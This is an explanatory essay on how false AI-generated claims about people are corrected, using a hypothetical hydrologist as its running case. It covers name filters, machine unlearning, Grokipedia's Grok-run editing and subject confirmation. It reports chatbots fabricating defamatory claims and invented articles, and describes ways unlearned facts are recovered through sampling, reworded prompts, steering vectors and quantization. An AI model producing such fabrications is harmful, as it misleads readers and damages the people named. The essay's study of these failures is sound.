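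The disagreement is about whether companies would still have to weigh their interests against the subject's. noyb believes the law would assume that the company's interest prevails. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes the Commission's original article more modestly, as confirming that legitimate interest is an available basis. Under that reading, a company would still have to justify each use. The right to object would remain, but Velting can hardly object to a use of her name that she doesn't know about, so Article 14 would matter more than it does now.

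The package would also add an exception to the ban on using sensitive data, so that a developer would not break the law merely because its training text mentioned someone's illness. The Commission's proposal required developers to remove such data when they found them or, if that would take disproportionate effort, to keep them out of the model's output. Such a rule would let a developer train on a page about the other woman's depression, but it would not give the directory site the right to publish that information under her name or Velting's.

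## How are false descriptions corrected, and do the corrections last?

The right to rectification entitles Nora Velting to a correction but does not specify how to make it last. Suppose a directory site's model takes the fine from an accurate newspaper report about the laboratory technician and adds a sentence about it to Velting's profile. A year later, a search engine has stored a copy of the profile, a developer has trained a new model on it, and a blogger has quoted it. The directory's owner could delete the sentence in a minute, but the stored copy, the new model and the blog post would stay the same.

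| Where the problem is | Who can act | Fix | How the fix can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newspaper article | The newspaper | Add a line that distinguishes the two women. | AI systems may still connect them. |
| The directory profile | The site's owner | Correct the sentence or delete the page. | The site regenerates the profile with the same error. |
| The search index | The search company | Replace the stored copy with the new version. | Other systems keep using an old copy. |
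| The new model | Its developer | Retrain the model, or alter its parameters. | The sentence returns under different conditions. |
| A chatbot's answers | The company that runs the chatbot | Filter out the sentence, or block her name. | The filter misses a rewording or stops accurate answers. |
| The blog post | The blogger | Correct or delete the quotation. | The blogger never hears about the error. |

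### Pages and stored copies

The newspaper article contains no mistake, so its editor could only add to it, perhaps with a line explaining that the technician is not the hydrologist who studies the Tessel Dam. A human reader would understand this at once, but the line would also put Velting's profession, the dam and the fine on one page, where an AI system could wrongly combine them again. Thomas Germain, the reporter with the invented hot-dog title, suspected that his article exposing the hoax had made the claim look better supported. Velting might do better with a separate page that describes her career without mentioning the fine, if AI systems find it.

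The directory profile looks easier to correct, but a site that generates profiles automatically will probably regenerate them, and the same model given the same search results may repeat the mistake. To prevent this, the owner would have to store the correction separately from the page and supply it to the model each time the profile is regenerated. Deleting the page would avoid the problem but would also remove the accurate statements about Velting's work. The next person who searches her name might then find the technician's court report at the top of the results.

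A search engine works from an index, a stored copy of the web that it updates by revisiting pages. It may revisit an obscure directory much less often than a news site, and until it revisits a corrected page, an AI summary can draw on the old text. The site's owner can ask the search company to revisit sooner. Chatbots may also keep their own copies, as the experiment with unique markers on test websites found. Updating these copies doesn't help if a model produces the false sentence from its parameters.

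### Filters and blocked names

A filter checks a model's answer before the user sees it. A narrow filter for Velting would stop answers that link her to a fine. It would have to catch paraphrases such as "penalised for tampering with test results" as well as the original wording, which usually requires a second model that also makes mistakes. A broad filter is much simpler because it stops every answer that contains her name.

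OpenAI used the broad kind. Around the end of November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT failed when it reached the name "David Mayer", and they soon found other names that had the same effect. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. An Ars Technica report reproduced in the AI Incident Database traced the failures to a hard-coded filter, a fixed rule that acts on the model's output. 404 Media tested three of these names and found that typing any of them anywhere in a prompt, even mid-conversation, made ChatGPT display an error message and end the chat. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left didn't get round the rule.

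ChatGPT described Hood, an Australian mayor, as having gone to prison for bribery, when he was actually a whistleblower in the case. TechSpot reports that he threatened to sue in 2023 and that OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also linked Turley, a law professor, to a sexual harassment scandal that never happened. The block stopped ChatGPT from repeating these stories in OpenAI's consumer apps, but according to Willison (2024), it did not affect the company's API, which other businesses use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. Those products could presumably still have produced the false claim about Hood.

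The filter matched the text of a name, so it affected anyone who shared that name. 404 Media could not tell which David Mayer OpenAI had in mind. A teacher who asked ChatGPT to make a seating plan from a class list that included a David Mayer would have got an error message. Particle.news' *ChatGPT Blocks Certain Names, Raising Concerns Over AI Content Filters* mentions teachers and developers among those whose work the filter might disrupt, but doesn't give a number. OpenAI soon unblocked David Mayer's name, but TechSpot found the other five names still blocked.

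Blocking a name can also harm the person it protects. ChatGPT could no longer tell a student about Zittrain's work on internet law, and refusing to discuss a named person invites speculation. 404 Media counted five threads about "David Mayer" on Reddit's conspiracy forum. Someone could also have put one of the blocked names in a document to stop other people from using ChatGPT on it.

Velting might gladly accept a block for a week while the company looked for something better. A permanent block would remove her from a tool people use to find hydrologists. It would also suppress accurate answers about the technician, whose fine is public record.

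### Removing a fact from a model

The most thorough fix is to retrain the model from scratch without the directory's profile. No company will do that for one person, because training costs too much. But developers release new models often, and a developer that kept a list of disputed pages could leave them out of the training data each time.

Two cheaper methods alter a model that already exists. Editing changes a particular association, so that a question about Velting's birthday leads to a different date. Unlearning is further training that tries to make the model behave as if it had never seen certain text. *QUAIL* (2026), a paper on using unlearning against misinformation, describes the usual arrangement. The developer divides examples into a forget set, which here would be the false profile, and a retain set of things the model should still know. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters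 to reduce the model's error on a text. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, does the opposite with the forget set:

> new parameters = old parameters + η × gradient of the error on the forget set

The gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of each step. After enough steps, the model gives the false profile a low probability. Too many steps also make the model worse at other tasks, so developers try to keep the changes small.

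Recent research suggests that these small changes often hide a fact instead of removing it. Tests can miss this because many use greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next word or part of a word. Chatbots usually choose at random, in proportion to the probabilities. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) cites work by Scholten and colleagues in which random sampling could retrieve supposedly forgotten knowledge from most models. Suppose an answer about Velting had a 60% chance of mentioning the fine before unlearning and a 1% chance afterward. A greedy test might never show the fine, but a service that answered 1,000 questions about her would still mention it about ten times.

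The user's wording can also bring back an unlearned fact. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that unlearning shifts the model's focus away from the key words in a question. The paper therefore tests whether emphasising those words recovers facts, changing only the prompt and using greedy decoding. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* describes this method as merely repeating the key words. An employer who has heard a rumour about Velting might do this accidentally by asking about "Velting, the court, the fine, the 2021 fine".

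*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) provides stronger evidence that the facts remain. The researchers took models that had unlearned facts about certain authors and added a steering vector, a set of numbers, to the models' internal calculations as they answered. The models then recovered some of the facts. The vector could not have supplied them, because the researchers had derived it from a different group of authors. A vector computed only from English text also recovered some facts in every other language tested, especially Chinese. The paper concludes that unlearning may be "more like suppression rather than removal".

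Suppression might be enough for Velting. An attacker after a secret can try steering vectors, which require access to the model's internals, but the manager who looks her up will only type a question. She needs the sentence to stay hidden in ordinary use, which includes random sampling of the model's answers.

So is quantization, which makes a model cheaper to run by rounding its parameters. Suppose the parameters range from −1 to 1. Rounding to 4 bits leaves 16 possible values, so each step is 2/16, or 0.125. If unlearning moved one parameter from 0.55 to 0.54, rounding erases the change because both numbers fall within the same step. With 8 bits there are 256 values and each step is about 0.008, so the change survives. *QUAIL* states that any change smaller than a step disappears, which is slightly too strong, since a small change can cross the boundary between two steps. With a step of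 0.125, about 8% of changes of 0.01 do so. The rest vanish, and much of what the model had unlearned may return. A company could therefore test its correction, find that it worked, and then undo it by quantizing the model for release.

Newer methods may have solved this problem. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) notes that simple processing can often recover unlearned knowledge, but its own method kept memorisation low after 4-bit quantization on two tests, one based on news and the other on books. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its method resisted recovery at both 8 and 4 bits. Some scores fluctuated at 4 bits, and the model became somewhat less useful in general, but the forgotten knowledge did not consistently return. Each paper tested its own method, and a method that withstands quantization may still fail against steering or a carefully worded prompt.

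No unlearning method addresses conflation. Even if the developer removed every trace of the directory's profile, the model could still retrieve the newspaper article or reproduce it from training, and attach it to Velting as the directory's model did. Adding the article to the forget set would remove a true fact about the technician from the model. If the developer makes a model unlearn a wrong birthday, the model may produce another date instead, unless the developer has also trained it to respond that the date is unknown.

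### Grok as editor

Grokipedia has the most closely studied correction system for AI-written biographies. A registered reader highlights a passage, clicks "Suggest Edit" and describes the change, with sources if possible. Grok, the model that writes the encyclopedia, then accepts or rejects the suggestion.

At first, outsiders could see little of this process. In November 2025, PolitiFact found no way to view past edits and could not tell whether a person or Grok corrected errors. It found that Grokipedia's entry on the singer Feist had an added claim that her father died in May 2021, with a citation to a 2017 article. Techyes' *Grokipedia update editing mess*, a copy of an article from The Verge, notes that the site displayed a count of 22,319 approved edits without showing what they were or who had suggested them. Grokipedia later had a public log on each article and, for a while, a live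 feed of edits.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University used that feed to study Grok's decisions. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok accepted 70% of people's suggestions and about two-thirds of its own. Its own suggestions had increased sharply in December and made up more than three-quarters of the total. The similar acceptance rates are mildly reassuring, because they suggest that Grok didn't approve its own suggestions automatically. But they don't show how many of the accepted changes were correct, and a model that reviews its own suggestion may well repeat the mistake that led to it.

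The results in the study were uneven. Grok sensibly rejected its own proposal to add a minor quarrel with a television host to the entry on the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. But Grok also suggested adding to Elon Musk's entry that the Epstein files had never mentioned him, one day after the release of a batch that mentioned him several times. Alexios Mantzarlis, who had co-written the earlier comparison of Grokipedia with Wikipedia, told CJR that he would not trust Grok by itself with fact-checking.

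### Charlie Savage's entry

Charlie Savage, a *New York Times* reporter who covers national security law, looked up his own Grokipedia entry in January 2026. He found the basic facts of his life accurate and more detailed than on Wikipedia, but he disputes the passages about criticism of his work point by point in *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* (Savage, 2026).

One passage concerned Kevin Clinesmith, a former FBI lawyer who pleaded guilty to a false statement charge for altering an email. Savage had criticised coverage of the case by Andrew McCarthy of the *National Review* in August 2020, and McCarthy had admitted his main error and said he was correcting it. Grokipedia instead described two articles that did not exist, one by Savage dated 30 July 2020 and a response in which McCarthy accused him of quoting selectively from Clinesmith's plea agreement.

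Another passage also reversed events, saying that the *Washington Examiner* had demanded that Savage retract his coverage of an investigation by the special counsel John Durham. Savage had in fact demanded a retraction from the *Examiner*, which corrected one of the two statements he called lies.

The entry's treatment of Savage's book *Power Wars* is more debatable. Charles Dunlap, a retired military lawyer, had complained that the book paid too little attention to lawyers in uniform, and Grokipedia presented this as an accusation of bias in favour of the Obama administration. Savage objects that Dunlap never made that accusation, but Dunlap did call the book "essentially a polemic". Grokipedia therefore exaggerated real criticism in this case, whereas the articles about Clinesmith were entirely invented.

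Savage suspects that xAI's instructions pushed Grok to find conservative criticism of him even where little existed. That would explain why the errors clustered in political passages, but he is inferring it from a single entry.

A reader using the pseudonym Virginia Belmont offered to try to correct the page. She was an experienced Wikipedia editor and had already suggested more than 100 changes to Grokipedia. Savage (2026) reproduces the results in *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*. Belmont first asked Grok to read Savage's blog post, confirm that it was accurate and make any necessary corrections. Grok rejected the request as too vague. It also objected that the only source was a self-published post by the person described, who might want to counter criticism.

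Savage thought this policy was reasonable in general, since politicians would otherwise delete mentions of their own scandals. But it left him with no way to prove that a particular article was never written, because nobody publishes a source saying so. A wrong date for a battle is easier to correct, since a reader can cite a history book with the right one.

Belmont then submitted a narrower request about that accusation alone. It pointed out that nobody could have quoted Clinesmith's plea agreement in July, because the agreement did not exist until 19 August 2020, and it included a press release from the Justice Department. This time Grok deleted the passage. The explanation it generated also described Savage's blog post as reliable because it came from the subject of the article, although Grok had earlier discounted the post for the same reason.

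Savage then made further requests himself. He hesitated because Wikipedia discourages people from editing their own entries, but decided that a page of false claims was different. Eventually he got Grok to fix or delete most of them. He needed a volunteer who knew the system, and his own skill as an investigative reporter to find a document that contradicted the story. Velting would find it harder to get the claim about her fine corrected. A court record that gave the technician's occupation and address might get Grok to correct it, if she could obtain one from a foreign court.

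### The rewrite and the freeze

Six weeks after Savage described his corrections, Grokipedia appears to have undergone a mass rewrite. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) date the rewrite to 14 March and found that it damaged the record of earlier decisions. The site's software attached each suggestion to a highlighted passage. When the rewrite changed those passages, suggestions that Grok had accepted appeared in the log as "rejected", with the message "Highlighted section not found".

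The labels did not necessarily match the articles. In the site's first week, Grok approved ten edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales. Nine of them now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include their content. Somebody in Savage's position could check the log after the rewrite and wrongly conclude that his correction had failed. If a rewrite did remove a correction, the log would show the same message.

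The number of decisions fell to essentially zero a few weeks later, after 25 April 2026. DiResta and Robertson had noticed suggestions that remained "in review" for more than six weeks, and wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics. They submitted an uncontroversial suggestion, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public for the first time, and found that other users' requests to add the same fact had been waiting since the day after the sale. They then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits, which revealed the drop in decisions. When they published their article in August, 13,002 suggestions were awaiting a decision.

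New suggestions arrived at an average of 216 a week after April. At that rate, only about 3,000 of the 13,002 in the backlog would have come in after the freeze, so most had presumably built up before it. A surge of spam is an unlikely explanation, because 97% of all suggestions were labelled as factual updates, and Grok had been approving or implementing 76.5% of those until the freeze. The label doesn't prove that the updates were accurate.

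The articles also seem to have stopped changing. DiResta and Robertson compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April, and none of the main texts had changed. Grokipedia's entry on DiResta repeated conspiracy theories about her former research team, so she has a grievance against the site, but anyone can check the findings against the archived pages and the site's own log.

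The site made no announcement to the people waiting. One frequent contributor wrote that someone he identified as an xAI employee had acknowledged his complaint but had no news. Thirteen people had submitted 42.6% of human suggestions, and one of them had made more than 8,000. The correction system would be fragile even if the reviewer never stopped, because it relies so heavily on a few people.

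Updates resumed in September, and version 0.3 of Grokipedia came out on the 30th. Some errors remained. When Bill Adair wrote about Grokipedia in November, it had two entries on him, and one included another man's baseball career.

Errors on a frozen Grokipedia page can mislead people who never visit it, because other AI systems cite Grokipedia. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by Ahrefs, a company that studies web searches, which found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had roughly 25 million, so Grokipedia remains a minor source. But it may be one of very few sources on an obscure person, and while that person's page was frozen, nobody could correct errors there that other systems might repeat.

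### Complaints to Google and OpenAI

Velting can appear in an AI Overview or a ChatGPT answer without having a Grokipedia entry, and she may not be a customer of Google or OpenAI. She could use Google's "Bad overview" button or its online form, but the experiences of the Munich publishers and James Keene suggest that submitting a complaint is easier than getting a lasting correction. OpenAI told the person who complained about a wrong date of birth that it could only block certain prompts.

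A company replying to Velting would help her by saying which layer it had changed. If Google had only removed one summary, she would know to search again with different words. If a chatbot company had added a filter, she could ask whether it also covered other businesses' products built on the model. If it had changed the model itself, she would need to test the next version too. If the company apologizes without explaining any of this, she has to discover any recurrence herself or hear about it from an employer.

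### Measuring a correction

Publishers should measure time to fix from the complaint until readers stop seeing the false statement, because a system can approve a change without making it. An average over a long period can also hide a breakdown. In Grokipedia's first months, the median suggestion received a decision in roughly three minutes, but by August, nobody had received a decision for three months. The median for the whole period would probably still have looked excellent then, because the 13,002 unresolved suggestions are less than 6% of the suggestions in DiResta and Robertson's sample. Publishers should therefore report their figures month by month and include unresolved complaints.

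Recurrence matters most for text that a model generates anew each time. Suppose a chatbot still mentions the fine in 1% of its answers about Velting. If the answers are independent, it takes 299 of them to bring the chance of never seeing the fine below 5%. Twenty answers without the fine would be weak evidence, since even a chatbot that mentioned it 13% of the time would produce such a run more than 5% of the time. Velting could hardly ask the same question 299 times, but a company could automate the test. It should also vary the wording, include questions that mention the fine, and repeat the test whenever it changes or compresses the model. For a directory profile, the equivalent test is to regenerate the page many times before publishing it.

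Copies are harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of them. A publisher can search for distinctive phrases from the false sentence when the complaint arrives and again a month later. If the sentence was on ten pages at first and is on seven a month later, the correction has reached three. It would help bloggers who link to the original address if the publisher left a short notice there that an earlier version confused Velting with somebody else, without repeating the accusation, which another AI system could pick up.

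Measures of how quickly an error is corrected and whether it recurs should be paired with a measure of how much accurate text is removed with it. OpenAI's block on the name "David Mayer" would have scored almost perfectly on speed and recurrence, because it worked at once and no error recurred, but it would also have removed every true statement about anyone with that name.

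## Can confirmation by the named person work at scale?

If a publisher showed Nora Velting her profile before anyone copied it, she would notice the false claim that she was fined in less than a minute, and the publisher would avoid most of the work of correcting it later. But the owner of a directory with 10,000 profiles would have to find 10,000 people, and most of them probably wouldn't reply. The owner has to decide beforehand what to do about those who don't.

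### Three designs

Under the most cautious design, the owner publishes nothing about Velting until she replies that the text is accurate. If she doesn't reply, the page stays offline, whether she dislikes it, plans to answer next week or never saw the email. This protects her well, but it would also let a corrupt mayor keep an accurate page about himself offline by not replying.

In another design, the owner sends Velting a draft and publishes it on a stated date unless she objects. Her silence then leads to publication, but it doesn't show that she approved, because the owner can't tell a subject who read the draft and silently agreed from one whose email address no longer works. A page published this way shouldn't carry a label saying that its subject confirmed it.

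Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave companies four weeks to correct their entries in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a public catalogue of 30 AI products that carry out tasks for their users. By publication, 23% had responded in some way, and only 4 of 30 had made substantive comments. The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), had a response rate of 36%. Most of the companies did not help check the catalogue, even though they had a commercial interest in their entries. The researchers had not relied on their replies, since a second person had already reviewed every entry.

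The third design is to publish first and invite the subject to claim the page and correct it. Google's knowledge panels, the boxes of facts beside its search results, work roughly this way. People who verify their identity can claim a panel and suggest changes. An error stays online from the first day until somebody acts. But the invitation never expires, so Velting could correct the page three years later, when a colleague first mentions it to her. A publisher that sets a deadline can offer the same advantage by accepting late objections.

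### The arithmetic

If the publisher puts the text online whether or not people reply, a simple formula gives the approximate benefit of asking them:

> share of errors removed ≈ reach × reply rate × share of errors noticed × share of corrections applied

Reach is the share of subjects the publisher can deliver a message to, and the reply rate is the share of those people who check the text and answer. As an example with invented rates, suppose a directory has 10,000 profiles and its publisher can reach 70% of the subjects, or 7,000 people. Of these, 20%, or 1,400 people, check their profiles and reply. They notice 90% of the errors in their profiles, and the publisher applies every correction. The share of errors removed is 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 1, or about 13%.

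Nearly all the remaining errors are in the 8,600 profiles that nobody checked. If the subjects who reply noticed every error instead of 90%, the share of errors caught would rise only from 12.6% to 14%. Doubling the reply rate would raise it to 25.2%.

Confirming first produces a very different result from the same replies. Suppose each profile contains one error. With a deadline, the directory publishes 10,000 profiles with 8,740 errors. If it confirms first, it publishes 1,400 profiles with 140 errors. The second directory is far more accurate, but only because it omits the other 8,600 profiles, including everything true in them.

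The subjects do this work without pay. At 15 minutes each, the 1,400 people who reply spend 350 hours on it. If all 10,000 replied, they would spend 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, on profiles they never asked for. Other sites may write about them as well. If 20 directories each sent Velting a profile, she would need five hours to check them.

The formula assumes that people with errors in their profiles reply as often as everyone else. They may well reply more often if the message includes the text, since an accusation of fraud is harder to ignore than a correct job title. If half of the reachable people with errors replied, the share removed would rise to about 32%. But several models describe obscure people less accurately than famous ones, and obscure people's addresses are often harder to find.

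The calculation also assumes that the text stays the same. Suppose Velting confirms her profile on 1 March and the directory regenerates it on 1 April. Her confirmation doesn't cover the new text, which may contain new errors and omit her corrections. If half of the corrected errors in the example came back, the benefit would fall from 12.6% to 6.3%. Asking all 10,000 people to check a new version every month would take up to 30,000 hours a year, and they would presumably soon stop answering.

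The directory could store confirmed claims separately, as it should store corrections, and copy them unchanged into each new version. It would then have to ask Velting only about new claims. She could also confirm a list of facts for a chatbot to retrieve, but she couldn't confirm in advance what the chatbot would write from them.

### How many people reply?

Researchers often email other researchers to ask about the recipients' work, so their studies are a good source of real response rates. Cook (2013), in *The Consensus Project self-rating data now available*, describes emailing more than 8,500 scientists to ask how far their papers endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming. About 1,200 (14%) rated their papers. Cook's request is close to asking Velting whether a summary of her views is right. But global warming is more controversial than most subjects, which may have encouraged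 some scientists to answer and discouraged others.

People respond more readily to an organisation they are already dealing with. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (2022) reports a survey of authors who had submitted papers to a computer science conference. The researchers asked those with several submissions to rank them, and received 35.5% of the possible rankings. A later set of questions had a response rate of 12.3%. The paper also cites a survey of authors at 56 other conferences, where response rates ranged from 0% to 59%.

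Systematic reviewers, who gather all the studies on a question, write to authors when a published paper omits something they need. Müller, Ficco and colleagues (2026), in *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses*, examined 377 of their own requests to authors of brain-imaging studies. Of these requests, 52% received a reply and 29% produced useful information. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis* of a set of cognitive tests, the reviewers emailed authors from 116 studies. They heard from 47 (40.5%), and 31 of those supplied data. *Evaluating the effectiveness, efficiency, cost and value of contacting study authors* reports a 43% response rate and cites similar projects with rates of 7.6% and 73%.

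These rates could be too low for a directory, because finding old data takes much longer than reading a short profile. But they are more likely too high. The requests came from fellow researchers, and many scientists consider answering questions about their papers part of their job. An email from an unknown directory looks like advertising or a scam.

Müller and colleagues also show why reach is hard to measure. When they used the email address printed in the paper, the odds of a reply were less than half what they were with a different address, probably because many researchers had changed jobs. The odds were about eight times as high when a member of the team knew the author personally. A directory that scrapes addresses from old publications will have many that no longer work, and the people running it will know almost none of its subjects.

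People named in newspaper stories are a closer match, because they check published text that concerns them. Slate describes a survey by Scott Maier, a journalism professor, of 3,600 people who had been sources for American newspaper stories. About 69% completed it, and they identified 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, roughly half of the stories the survey covered. That response rate is by far the highest among the large groups discussed here, but the sources had already talked to a reporter, and the questions came from a professor instead of the newspaper.

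Few of these people had complained before Maier asked them. According to Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007), earlier research had found that sources reported errors to the newspaper in only about 11% of the flawed stories. A directory that publishes first and waits for people to find their pages should expect a similarly low rate, and would do much better to write to them.

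Replies also achieve nothing unless the publisher acts on them. In Maier's survey, 130 sources said they had asked for a correction, and the newspapers printed four corrections.

### What happened when people checked their credit reports

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ran the most thorough test of whether people can correct records about themselves. It studied credit reports, which three national agencies compile and American lenders use to decide whom to lend to. FTC official Maneesha Mithal told the Senate that 1,001 consumers each went through their reports with a trained associate, looking for errors that could affect their credit. They checked 2,968 reports in total.

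Of the 1,001 participants, 262 (26%) found a potentially important error and disputed it. The agencies then changed something for 206 of them (79%). This altered the credit scores of 129 people. About 5% of all participants moved into a better risk category, which could mean cheaper loans.

These results are encouraging for cases where somebody checks. But people had good reason to check carefully, since an error could cost them money, and they had an expert to help them. Federal law also requires the agencies to have a dispute procedure. People listed in a directory would have none of these advantages, apart from whatever European data protection law gives them. Most entries in a credit report are also easier to verify than a claim about somebody's views, because a lender has a record of the payment.

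Getting people to take part was much harder. Turner, Varghese and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies*, put the response rate at 3.9% for the FTC's study and 4.1% for a similar study by their own organisation, the Policy & Economic Research Council. Both studies asked for far more than a quick look at a profile, so a directory would probably get a higher rate. However, Turner and colleagues also cite a 1992 study, commissioned by the credit industry, in which only 8% of people turned down by lenders requested their credit reports, although they had an obvious reason to.

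The FTC later surveyed 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved. Of these, 37 accepted that the disputed information was correct, so a person's objection to a record is not always right. The other 84 still believed something was wrong, and half planned to drop the dispute. Negative information that an agency had removed came back in only two cases, about 1% of the people whose reports had changed. A credit agency stores facts as separate records, whereas a model may rewrite the whole profile, which could bring back a removed error.

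The table puts some of these rates into the formula, one at a time, and keeps the other invented rates from the example.

| Rate changed | Reach | Reply | Noticed | Applied | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 20% | 90% | 100% | 12.6% |
| Replies as in Maier's survey | 70% | 69% | 90% | 100% | 43% |
| Replies as in Cook's survey | 70% | 14% | 90% | 100% | 9% |
| Replies as in the FTC study | 70% | 3.9% | 90% | 100% | 2.5% |
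| Corrections as in the FTC study | 70% | 20% | 90% | 79% | 10% |
| Corrections as in Maier's survey | 70% | 20% | 90% | 3% | 0.4% |

The figures in the rows with real reply rates may be slightly too low, because some surveys count an undelivered email as a missing reply, so the formula subtracts those unreachable people twice. Even without the formula's subtraction for unreachable people, asking people would leave most errors in place unless they answered a directory as readily as they answered Maier.

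### Do people notice errors about themselves?

The example assumes that people notice 90% of the errors in their profiles. That seems reasonable for a false conviction or the wrong employer, but people are bad at noticing changes to their own opinions.

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) tested whether people notice changes to their own stated political views. During Sweden's 2010 election campaign, they asked people how far they agreed with 12 political statements, such as that the government should raise gasoline taxes. While each participant filled in the form, the experimenter secretly filled in another with answers that favoured the opposing side, then stuck it over the original without the participant noticing. The researchers altered an average of 6.8 answers for each of 113 participants and asked them to explain some of these.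 Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they discussed, and 47% of participants corrected none. Those who described themselves as politically engaged did no better than the rest.

Correction rates have varied widely in other experiments of this kind. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12% of the altered answers in one experiment and 41% in another. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants corrected 61%, but 72% of them missed at least one of three changes.

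These participants believed they had marked the answers themselves a few minutes earlier, so they had little reason to be suspicious. Velting would know that a machine had written her profile. But she might still read that she thinks the town "must" remove the Tessel Dam, remember recommending removal, and confirm the claim without recalling that she wrote "should probably". If subjects noticed only 22% of the errors about their views, the example's benefit for those errors would fall from 12.6% to about 3%.

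People also read carelessly when the text is long. In *Interviewee Transcript Review*, Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe (2009) sent 51 people in Canadian health care transcripts of their interviews and asked for corrections within two weeks. Only 22 (43%) responded. Some who returned a transcript admitted they had not read it carefully because it was too long or awkward to read. Even fewer people may accept when researchers only offer a transcript. In *Digital Health Needs of Women With Postpartum Depression*, 7 of 31 participants checked theirs, and in *Co-developing a Mental Health and Wellbeing Chatbot With and for Young People*, 2 of 15 asked for a copy.

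The interviewees who did respond to Hagens and colleagues corrected 39 transcription errors. They also fixed six mistakes they had made in the interview, such as wrong names and dates, that probably nobody else would have caught. But a researcher had already found the vast majority of transcription errors by listening to the recordings. Hagens and colleagues concluded that, for accuracy alone, it was better to check the transcript first and then ask people specific questions.

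### Self-interest and the veto

Seven of the same interviewees removed a total of 39 statements from their transcripts. Two of them took out comments that the researchers considered particularly important or controversial. The researchers left the deleted statements out of their analysis because the interviewees had a right to withdraw them. That rule is sensible for volunteers in a study but would be a bad one for a public profile of the corrupt mayor.

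Wikipedia has dealt with this problem for years. Its conflict of interest guideline is less strict than Bill Adair supposed when he left his own biography alone. The guideline strongly discourages people from editing articles about themselves, but they can disclose who they are and propose changes on the discussion page, where other editors decide whether to accept them. They can also fix defamation or a serious error directly if they then alert Wikipedia's volunteers.

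The guideline mainly addresses the tendency of people with a personal stake to add promotional text and leave out criticism. Under it, editors who handle their requests, especially requests from paid representatives, should search for independent sources instead of relying on those supplied. They should also check for important omissions and for unnecessary detail that buries something negative. An editor who simply accepts a large amount of text produces an article that is "ghostwritten by the subject without the readers' knowledge". If a directory labelled such a page "confirmed", the page would be more misleading, since readers would probably assume that somebody independent had checked it.

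A publisher can listen to a person's objection without giving them a veto. The Wikipedian's *Public Lives* describes Jim Hawkins, a British radio presenter who had spent five years trying without success to get his Wikipedia article deleted. Wikipedia did remove his exact date of birth after an official request on his behalf, under a policy that lets the subjects of biographies ask for this. The removal gave him some privacy while withholding very little from the public.

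Journalists make a similar distinction between checking facts with a source and quote approval, which lets sources approve their quotations before publication. In 2012, *The New York Times* told its reporters to refuse if a source demanded quote approval as a condition of an interview. The objection is that an official can say something revealing and then replace it with something harmless. But a reporter who reads a technical explanation back to a hydrologist may catch a mistake, and can still decide what to print.

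Subjects may also give a revised account of their past. Velting is the best source on what she thinks now, and a profile that omits her change of mind about the Tessel Dam would be wrong. But the directory should keep her 2019 recommendation even if she asks for it to be deleted, because she did make it and the town may have acted on it. The 2019 paper is better evidence of what she wrote than her memory is.

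Authors can still correct a reader who has seen only part of their work. In the climate project, some papers were rated both by volunteers and later by their own authors. The volunteers, who read only the abstracts, judged that 37% of these papers endorsed human-caused warming. The authors rated the full papers and put the figure at 63%. Some authors may have read their present views into old papers, but an abstract often leaves out what the rest of the paper makes clear.

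### Reaching the right person

A confirmation is worthless if it comes from somebody else. A fraudster could claim a surgeon's profile and confirm qualifications he made up, or a rival could object in Velting's name and get her page removed. Wikipedia's failed proposal on BLP courtesy deletion would have let some little-known people have their biographies deleted on request. It suggested telephoning the subject at work rather than relying on webmail, since anyone can open a webmail account. A phone call would work for Velting while she is employed at an institute with a switchboard, but not after she retires.

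If the publisher made its checks stricter by asking for a passport, many people would sensibly refuse to send one to a website they had never heard of, and those who agreed would give the site more of their personal data. The publisher could instead match the check to the request. An email from Velting's work address might be enough to correct her job title, while a request to delete a conviction should require a court record and stronger proof of identity.

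Honest mistakes are also possible, particularly when the profile conflates two people. A system that has attached the technician's fine to Velting may attach the technician's email address to her as well. The technician would then receive a profile of "Nora Velting" that includes her own fine. If she skimmed it, she might confirm the fine without noticing the sentence about the Tessel Dam, and the directory would have a real person's confirmation of a false statement about someone else.

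Sending the draft to the wrong person can also cause the harm that confirmation is meant to prevent. Hagens and colleagues warn that sending a transcript to the wrong interviewee could do enough damage to outweigh the benefit of the whole exercise. Sending a false accusation to a stranger could count as publication under American defamation law. The message should therefore first ask a harmless question about identity, such as whether the recipient is the hydrologist at the Tessel Water Institute, and show the rest only after she confirms this.

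### The dead and people at risk

Dead people cannot confirm what is written about them. An encyclopedia that required confirmation could have no entry on Alan Turing, and if it set a deadline for replies, his silence would mean nothing. Relatives can supply a birthplace or a photograph, but they may want to protect his reputation or their own. Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest guideline therefore also covers writing about dead friends and relatives. Archives and published biographies are usually better sources, and a publisher should write to a family only with a question that no one else can answer.

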